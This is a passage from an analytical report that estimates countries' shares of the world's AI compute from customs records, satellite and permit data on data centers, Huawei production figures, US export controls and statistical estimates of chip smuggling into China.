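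### Assembly countries and re-exports

Many chips make several stops after they leave Taiwan. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher on CSET's study of location verification, describes a typical route in which a chip passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. If those companies are in different countries, several countries may record an import of the same chip.

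Suppose Taiwan exports $10 billion of AI boards: $4 billion to the United States, $4 billion to Mexico and $2 billion to Malaysia. Mexican factories build all of theirs into servers for American customers. Malaysian factories send half of theirs to the United States and sell the rest to local data centers. Leaving aside the value that assembly adds, the figures would be:

| | Recorded imports | Share of imports | Boards that stay | True share |
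|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $9 billion | 60% | $9 billion | 90% |
| Mexico | $4 billion | 27% | $0 | 0% |
| Malaysia | $2 billion | 13% | $1 billion | 10% |
| Total | $15 billion | 100% | $10 billion | 100% |

The raw shares overstate the assembly country's holdings and understate the final destination's. Subtracting each country's exports from its imports fixes this in the example, but in practice assembly adds value. If the Mexican factories add memory, ordinary processors and cabinets and charge $5 billion for the servers, Mexico appears to have exported $1 billion more AI hardware than it received. The researcher therefore has to estimate the value of the chips inside each server and track only that value.

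Mexico is the easier case because more than 80% of its AI-related exports went to the United States in the second quarter of 2025, according to Federal Reserve figures. Most of the AI equipment that passes through its factories therefore probably belongs in the US total.

Malaysia is harder to estimate because it assembles servers, hosts data centers and serves as a transit point. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, describes a plant in the state of Johor where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks since 2023. In late 2024, the American company Super Micro began shipping from a new plant in Johor that can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Global technology companies are also building data centers in Malaysia, and Alibaba Cloud opened its third there in July 2025.

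Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, could not say whether the equipment was for Malaysian data centers or for smuggling into China. Some of it may also have gone into servers for legitimate customers abroad. The chips would count toward a different country's total in each case.

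Hong Kong causes a different kind of double counting. United Nations trade data treat it and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip shipped from one to the other counts as an export, as AEI notes. A chip that goes from Taiwan to the mainland through Hong Kong also counts as an import twice, once in each territory. Adding the two territories' imports together includes both counts unless the researcher subtracts the trade between them. This may help explain why the two territories still account for a quarter of the import value after the correction for ordinary equipment.

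### From dollars to compute

The last two steps are to convert the value of the chips into compute and to add chips that never crossed a border. In simplified form:

compute in country *c* = value of AI chips imported and kept × H100-equivalents per dollar + domestic production

Computing power per dollar varies widely between chips. At the prices in Epoch AI's sales data, a billion dollars buys H20s equivalent to about 12,500 H100s, or Google TPUv7s equivalent to roughly 190,000. The product codes do not distinguish between these chips, so researchers need other evidence of which models each country received.

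Using one rate for every country would bias the result against the United States. American buyers got nearly all the TPUs and had access to Blackwell chips, while China's legal imports were mostly slower models such as the H20. Much of the gap between China's share of import value (a quarter) and its share of compute (a tenth) could come from this step.

Domestic production matters most for China, where Huawei's chips made up nearly two-thirds of the compute that companies had acquired without smuggling by the end of 2025. An estimate based only on imports would miss any of these chips that never left the country. They can be added from sales data, but this part of the customs estimate is then no more certain than that data.

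### What the explorer adds

The 72% for the United States is close to the 75% that Pilz and colleagues found in cluster records. The two estimates differ more for countries other than the United States and China, which have about 18% of the compute in the customs estimate but about 10% in the older cluster dataset. That fits a known weakness of the cluster search, which could easily miss projects that the English- and Chinese-language press didn't cover.

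China's 10% also falls within the 7–14% range that Epoch AI's ownership data imply for the end of 2025 once smuggled chips are included. This is only somewhat reassuring because the two figures are probably not independent. Both come from Epoch AI and rely on estimates of chip prices, chip speeds and Huawei's output.

何 reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, which would make the average chip there about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. 何 also reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's summary of the explorer does not include these figures. 何's news report also wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its numbers deserve some caution.

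The 78% is at least plausible. If the world total was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and was growing 2.5 times a year, about 37% of all compute acquired by mid-2026 arrived in those last six months. If the American share was 78% in those months and 72% over the whole period, it must have been about 69% up to the end of 2025. A rise from 69% to 78% would be a large change in the flow of new chips, and the cumulative share would keep rising if the American share of new chips stayed at 78%.

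### Customs records and cluster records side by side

The two kinds of evidence can be compared over the same months using the Federal Reserve note. The first column below shows where cluster capacity was added between December 2024 and July 2025. The second shows each country's share of AI-related imports by value from January to July 2025, with Hong Kong included in China.

| | Cluster capacity added | AI-related imports |
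|---|---|---|
| United States | 87% | 40% |
| China | 2% | 25% |
| European Union | 6% | 8% |
| Others | 5% | 27% |

Neither column is a good estimate of where new AI compute went. In the cluster records, China's capacity grew by only 3% in seven months, from 349 to 359 EFLOPS, while American capacity grew by 52%. Growth that slow is hard to believe when China was importing billions of dollars of computer equipment a month and making its own AI chips. This supports the staff's decision to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The import column is too high, because it includes ordinary computers and goods that China and Hong Kong sent on to other countries.

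The American figure in the first column is also slightly too high. Recorded American capacity rose by about 100 EFLOPS in September 2024, which matches the first 100,000 chips at xAI's Colossus. It rose by another 198 EFLOPS in February 2025, which matches the site's full 200,000 chips. The staff seem to have added the site's two records together, which counted the first 100,000 chips twice. Correcting this would lower the American share of added capacity from 87% to about 84%.

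The staff and Pilz and colleagues both use Epoch AI's records, but the staff count 349 EFLOPS in China at the end of 2024, while Pilz and colleagues count 146. The staff added up every reported cluster, so they probably included the large multi-campus projects that Pilz and colleagues left out. By July 2025, the United States had 69% of the staff's total and China had 18%.

### Transit trade and false declarations

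Customs estimates also depend on shippers declaring their goods accurately. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since 2025, which gives smugglers a reason to hide their shipments. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 AI servers in its free trade zone, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The shipper had declared them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop on the way to another Asian country. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second case in October, in which the servers were falsely labelled "electric components".

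Computer components probably belong under 8473.30, so the shipment with that label could still have appeared in a broad total like the Federal Reserve's, but not in a count of complete servers. Electric components usually fall under other headings, so the shipment labelled that way could have been missing from both. Estimates can also miss goods in transit, because countries generally leave them out of their import and export statistics.

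Both seizures were tiny compared with the trade as a whole. The October shipment was worth less than 1% of the value of the computer systems that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in March 2025 alone. The seizures show how chips can escape the statistics but give little idea of how many do.

Comparing the records of both trading partners can reveal larger gaps. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This comparison fails when smugglers use false labels at both ends or avoid customs entirely.

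Unlike national totals, records of individual shipments can show the importer and sometimes the chip. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used such records to look for diverted chips. It expects the true volume to be higher than its count, because it covered only six months and included only chips named explicitly in the documents.

C4ADS also cites press reports that one Southeast Asian company, Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. At H100 prices, that would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of the world total at the end of 2025. A wrong guess about where one such importer sent its chips could greatly change a smaller country's estimated share, though it would barely affect the American one.

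### Chips acquired and chips in use

Like the sales data, the explorer's headline shares count compute acquired since 2022, not the compute running on a given day. Chips may sit in storage because they are waiting to be installed or because a company is stockpiling them before expected restrictions. Imports of AI-related goods by China and Hong Kong jumped from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $12.1 billion in April, the month the United States restricted sales of the H20. The timing suggests stockpiling, but the product codes do not show how much of the increase was AI chips.

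Idle chips could lower the American share of running compute, but not by enough to erase the lead. With the same growth rate and the reported 78%, the American share would have been about 69% at the end of June 2026 if none of the chips acquired in the first half of the year were running. If only the American chips from those six months were idle, the share would still have been about 61%.

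## Estimates from satellite images, permits and construction plans

Customs records can show that a chip reached a country, but not whether it is running. Satellite images can help with this for the largest sites. A big AI data center takes a year or more to build, covers a lot of ground and needs a lot of cooling, usually from equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements to estimate how much compute a site has and when it began operating.

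### From cooling equipment to compute

The researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of it for freshly cleared land and very large buildings. They can tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of banks of cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

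American operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number and size of the units. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power, although some of the largest sites have much less backup.

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates its power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

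IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other needs typically add 20–40% at peak. The researchers estimate a cooling unit's capacity by counting and measuring its fans and comparing them with the specifications of hundreds of products. For example, a Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

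Few cases agree that closely. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other estimates Epoch AI had for comparison, and Epoch AI had already tuned the model on some of the same cases. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

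The last step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networking

The researchers usually do not know which chips a site contains, so they assume it has the kind its owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

### Abilene worked through

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings full of Nvidia chips that belong to Oracle. Epoch AI got figures for each building's total power from six sources. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it chose 147. The developer, Crusoe, says the computing equipment accounts for 103 megawatts of this. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that six buildings with 618 megawatts were ready, which is exactly 103 megawatts per building.

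The chip counts in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, work out to 50,400 chips per building, or about 2,040 watts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.53 H100s, so a building has about 127,000 H100-equivalents and eight buildings have 1.02 million. If cooling were the only evidence, the factor of 1.4 would give the site a range of roughly 730,000 to 1.43 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for any mistake about the chips.

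The estimated opening dates are less certain than the estimated power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts the last two buildings as operating from 1 November 2026. It bases this date on Building 8 looking in March like Building 3 had the previous September, and on Building 3 supposedly opening seven months after that. But the same page dates Building 3's opening to late May, eight months after September, which would put Building 8's opening in late November.

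These estimates for four sites show that the type of chip can matter as much as the power. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha | Several generations of TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
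| Huawei Horinger, China | Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, so a wrong guess about the chips can greatly change an estimate of a site's compute. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had decided that many of the chips were Nvidia H20s and older Ascends. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed.

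### The tracker in 2026

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July the database included more than 60 sites operating or under construction, three of them in China. All the sites together had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

The last two figures are inconsistent. If 12 million were 27% of the world total, that total would be about 44 million, but the sales estimates imply only about 34 million by the end of July, even counting every chip sold. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026) gives clearer figures for the end of March, when the operating sites had 5.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26% of a world total of 20.2 million.

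Epoch AI also published a table of sites with that article in June, listing the compute it expected each site to add. On that schedule, a little over 9 million H100-equivalents would have been running by the end of July, and nearly 30 million by spring 2028. These sums leave out a test entry that duplicates Google's Omaha site. The 12 million therefore probably includes some hardware that was not yet running, and the 27% may date from the spring.

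The database has since grown quickly, and by 30 November it listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 44% in September and 46% in early December, but the later figure is so uncertain that coverage may not have risen.

Outsiders can check only some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis sometimes disagree, even about the largest sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

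### Huawei's Horinger site

The most detailed public estimate of a Chinese site is Cottier's November 2026 study of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have so few cooling towers that they probably do not hold powerful AI chips, so Cottier left them out of the estimate. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

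Three of the four buildings appear to be running. In some images the cooling fans have colored "ghosts" because they were turning, and in one there seems to be water vapor above a tower. A local government notice suggests that the fourth building was finished in September but not yet in operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that only about 76% of the rack space is in use, the reported rate for the area, which leaves 170 megawatts for the three buildings.

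Cottier inferred that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

This is about 7% of the 1.11 million that the database then gave for SpaceX's Colossus 2. The interval for Horinger corresponds to 3–13%, so the gap is large even at the upper end. Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger and got about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. Matching Colossus 2's power would therefore not close the gap unless Huawei's chips also improved.

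The percentage is already out of date. By 30 November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which makes Horinger 5.5% as large. Horinger's fourth building should bring it to about 104,000 in late December, or 7% again. A fifth, due in early 2028, would bring it to 141,000. In the June table, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana reaches 3.7 million at about the same time.

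Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier thinks two others, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu, probably match or slightly exceed it, though the revised figure for Wuhu is well below Horinger's. The June table also listed Alibaba's site in Zhangbei at 130,000 H100-equivalents. All of these figures are far below those for the largest American sites.

Company claims can give a very different impression of a site's size. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that Envision Group has built what the company calls the world's largest "single-unit" AI computing facility. Epoch AI lists the site at 118 megawatts and 48,000 H100-equivalents. It has slightly more power than one of the eight buildings at Abilene, but less than half of that building's compute.

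### Why the sites do not add up to national shares

Readers can use the June table to calculate what each country's share of the world's compute would be if there were none outside the tracked sites. The customs estimates cover a slightly different period.

| | Tracked sites, end of March 2026 | Customs estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91% | 72% |
| China | 3% | 10% |
| Others | 6% | 18% |

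Malaysia has almost 6% in the first column, twice China's share, because of one large site in Johor. If the customs shares are about right, the tracker covered roughly a third of American compute but only about 8% of compute elsewhere.

Several features of the method cause this. The researchers give priority to sites with the most compute, most of which are American. They mostly leave out data centers that opened before 2024, and they give less attention to sites under 100 megawatts, although together these could hold a lot of compute. Permits are harder to find in many other countries. The cooling model also doesn't work for some buildings. For example, Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

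China's compute may also be more scattered. If China had a tenth of the world total in November, or roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger would have about 2% of China's compute, while Colossus 2 would have nearly 5% of the American total. A method that works best on very large sites will miss more of the compute in a country that has few such sites.

Counting sites instead of adding up their compute causes a different error, because Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the database less dominated by American ones. The count of three Chinese sites out of 60 partly results from that choice. The tracker is much more useful for comparing the largest sites and seeing which projects are actually under construction.

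### Planned sites and what gets built

If every project in the same June table finished on schedule, the American share of tracked compute would hardly change, from 91% in March 2026 to 89% in spring 2028. Most of the foreign growth would come from Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, with 2 million H100-equivalents. The forecast probably overstates the American share, because researchers can see fewer plans in countries that do not publish permits.

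Announced plans in the Gulf are larger. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and an agreement to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If all of them were Blackwells, they would add about 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 4% of the computing power the world would acquire in 2026 at recent growth rates. That would be a large share for a small country, but it would not threaten the American lead.

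Europe is further behind. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories" in June 2025, but a year later nobody had started building one, according to a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy. They estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than New Carlisle. In the *Compute Forecast* scenario from Europe 2031, Europe raises its share from 5% to 15% by 2031, but only if it adopts a far more ambitious policy. Most of the new capacity would arrive in the last two years.

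In Asia, the June table shows the Johor site growing from 280,000 to 490,000 H100-equivalents during 2026. Chip counts can make China's announced projects seem larger than they are. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data center with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so the new cluster would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Horinger today.

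Plans often slip, even when construction is well under way. Several of the dates in the June table have now passed, so its forecasts can be compared with what Epoch AI later recorded:

| Site | Expected in June | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.02 million on 1 November |
| Lake Mariner, New York | 270,000 by 31 October | 293,000 on 31 October |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by 21 June | 818,000 on 19 October |
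| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 1.0 million by 1 October | 770,000 on 30 November |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 990,000 by 15 November | Below 769,000 on 30 November |

Two sites were on time, New Carlisle was four months late, and the other two had not reached the expected level by the end of November. Some of the shortfall may come from revised estimates rather than delays. In October, Epoch AI also cut the final projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million.

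Projects that are still mostly plans are even less certain. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, had no capacity when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* described it, but is planned to have 4.2 million H100-equivalents by late 2028. OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft then took over an adjacent 900-megawatt site, so much of the capacity may still be built in Texas. A canceled project changes national shares only if the chips end up in another country.

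### American power limits

Electricity is the most likely reason for chips to go elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project in the United States takes 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 22 in the UAE, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The American figure assumes a favorable state such as Texas. In Northern Virginia, a new data center can wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

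Many American developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, which can save a year or more. But the power costs more, and GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold its output through 2028. On-site generation also becomes harder as sites grow from hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts.

IFP, an American think tank, argues that if trends continue, most new AI data center capacity will have to be outside the United States. It estimates that growth in global AI power demand will equal 60–330% of the growth in American power generation. This range is too wide to settle the question, because at 60%, new American power plants could in principle supply all the world's new AI data centers if other industries did not need too much of the electricity.

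Better chips also need less power for the same compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's compute will rise 4.5-fold by 2028 while its IT power rises only 1.7-fold. A country with limited electricity can therefore still add compute quickly if it can buy the newest chips. China has the opposite problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. But AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026.

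### How long the American lead might last

In 2025, Pilz and colleagues forecast that the United States would keep its lead for at least six more years, to 2031. In a note under their chart of country shares, they warned that the shares "may change dramatically" as chip production grows. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues called the American lead fragile.

Their argument rests on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. The United States ranks second, after the UAE. A one-year delay would cost an American project about $540 million of its roughly $10 billion value, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The UAE would fall to sixth if a long war with Iran delayed its project by a year and raised insurance and construction costs.

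These changes in rank come from small differences in value. The UAE's advantage over the United States is only about 3.5%, and a one-year delay costs an American project about 5.5%. A company might accept that loss to stay near its existing sites and staff. The model also leaves out China, the only country with a recorded share near large enough to challenge the American lead soon. It shows that American delays could push some projects abroad, but not that another country would overtake the United States.

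The rapid growth in compute is a better reason for doubt. If the world total keeps multiplying by 2.5 each year, the chips installed today will make up only about 2% of it in March 2031. Even if it multiplies by only 1.5 each year, they will make up less than a fifth. The American lead in 2031 will therefore depend mostly on chips that nobody has made yet. Most construction plans cover only the next two or three years, so they show where few of those chips will go.

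Pilz and colleagues' forecast seems likely to hold until about 2028, since most of the largest sites under construction are American. After that, it depends on their other argument, that the United States dominates chip design and can restrict exports. For the UAE to take the lead, American officials would have to let it import a larger number of advanced chips than American companies install at home. China would need to make or obtain many times more chips than it does now. Even if neither happened, the American share could fall a long way if many countries each built a little more.

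## China's compute: official imports, domestic chips and smuggling

How close China is to challenging the American lead depends on how much compute it already has, but China's total is the most uncertain of the large national totals. Epoch AI estimates that American companies owned between 78% and 94% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the high estimate is about 1.2 times the low one. Its estimate for China ranges from 1.4 million to 2.7 million, almost a factor of two, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in.

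Chinese companies legally buy chips from American designers (mainly Nvidia) and Chinese designers (mainly Huawei), and they also buy smuggled chips. Outsiders know Nvidia's legal sales to China fairly well and Huawei's output less well. Their knowledge of smuggling comes from court cases, journalists and odd patterns in trade data.

### Export controls by date

Legal supply has depended on a series of rules from the US Commerce Department.

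| Date | American rule | Effect on legal supply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License requirement for the most advanced AI chips | Nvidia replaced the A100 and H100 with the A800 and H800 in China |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits that cover more chips | Sales of the A800 and H800 ended, and Nvidia introduced the H20 in 2024 |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | H20 sales stopped |
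| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for chips up to the H200's performance | Up to about a million H200s became eligible, but few reached the mainland |
| November 2026 | Licenses for chips going to five more countries and to data centers that serve Chinese companies | Too recent to measure |

The October 2023 rule reduced China's compute more than the 2022 rule did. The A800 and H800, sold to China under the 2022 rule, did AI arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100. The main difference was that they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The H20, sold under the 2023 rule, is only about a seventh as fast as the H100.

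The United States lifted its restriction on H20 chips in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the five countries as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Commerce Department chose them because chips sent there could end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

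### Legal Nvidia sales

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had legally bought Nvidia chips with the computing power of about 400,000 H100s. H20s made up more than half of that compute. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the April 2025 rule.

The H200 could have added much more, since it is as fast as an H100. The January 2026 rule limits a supplier's exports to half the volume it ships to American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this would allow 787,000 to one million H200s. A million would have almost doubled the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had bought legally from Nvidia or Huawei by the end of 2025. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January.

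Few of these chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips entered under Chinese import licenses in August. Each company's US license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

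In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia told investors that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

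These reports are hard to reconcile. IFP puts the price of Chinese orders at around $27,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost $16 billion. If earlier deliveries were negligible, either Nvidia and its partners still own most of the stored chips, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

The stored chips equal about a third of China's estimated compute at the end of 2025, so whether they are counted affects national shares. A customs estimate that treats Hong Kong as part of China would include them. A count of chips running on the mainland would leave them out, and so would an ownership estimate if nobody in China has bought them yet.

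A dataset that covers only data center chips would also miss graphics cards. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful card that complies with the export rules. If each card were a fifth as fast as an H100, 3 million would add 600,000 H100-equivalents. However, ordered chips are not always delivered, as the H200 has shown.

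### Chinese-made chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are about seven times as fast on average, so the gap in compute is wider, with 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips would provide under 4% as much compute as Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals.

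The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production by type of memory. The last column is calculated from the speed of each chip.

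| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

About two-fifths of this compute depends on foreign memory. Many of the 910Cs also contain processor silicon from TSMC in Taiwan, so "Chinese-made" is a loose description. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's.

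Other estimates of Chinese production vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026, but based this on assumptions it called very aggressive. One was that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates at the time. Epoch AI now treats 800,000 as the most likely figure.

In March, IFP wrote that a million H200s would have about four times the computing power of the AI chips China could make in 2026. That implies its output would be roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone. The difference may partly depend on whether chips with foreign parts count as Chinese.

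Huawei also has Chinese competitors, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Huawei is expected to have 60% of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The other 40% would add about 590,000 H100-equivalents if it provided as much compute per dollar as Huawei's chips, although some of those chips could be Nvidia's.

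These figures do not account for Huawei's less mature software. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Known cases of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. These figures exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

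The estimate starts from 12 cases that prosecutors or journalists have described.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases make up almost 90% of the compute, and both are uncertain. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it gives a value, $510 million, only for those that arrived in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China.

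According to press reports, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of the other 50,000 having reached China.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI makes two estimates of the same quantity. One starts from chips that left the legal supply chain, using this calculation in simplified form:

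smuggled compute = compute in known cases × fraction that reached China ÷ fraction of smuggling that investigators detect

At the middle of its assumptions for the two big cases, Epoch AI counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips. Adding the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to 153,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000 (153,000 ÷ 0.25). Epoch AI's full model draws each input at random many times, and its median for this side of the estimate is 530,000.

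The estimate depends most on the detection rate. In the same calculation, a rate of 80% gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and 10% gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI's 90% interval is almost the same, at 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

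The other estimate starts from the market for smuggled chips inside China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ fraction of smuggled chips that pass through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which multiply to 117,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, the total for the year is about 143,000. For 2024 and 2025 combined, this side of the model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

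Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. The combined interval is narrower than either original because high draws from one estimate are often averaged with low draws from the other. This narrowing is reasonable if the two estimates have unrelated errors, but both rely on some of the same press reports and may count some of the same chips. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

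### Earlier estimates and black-market prices

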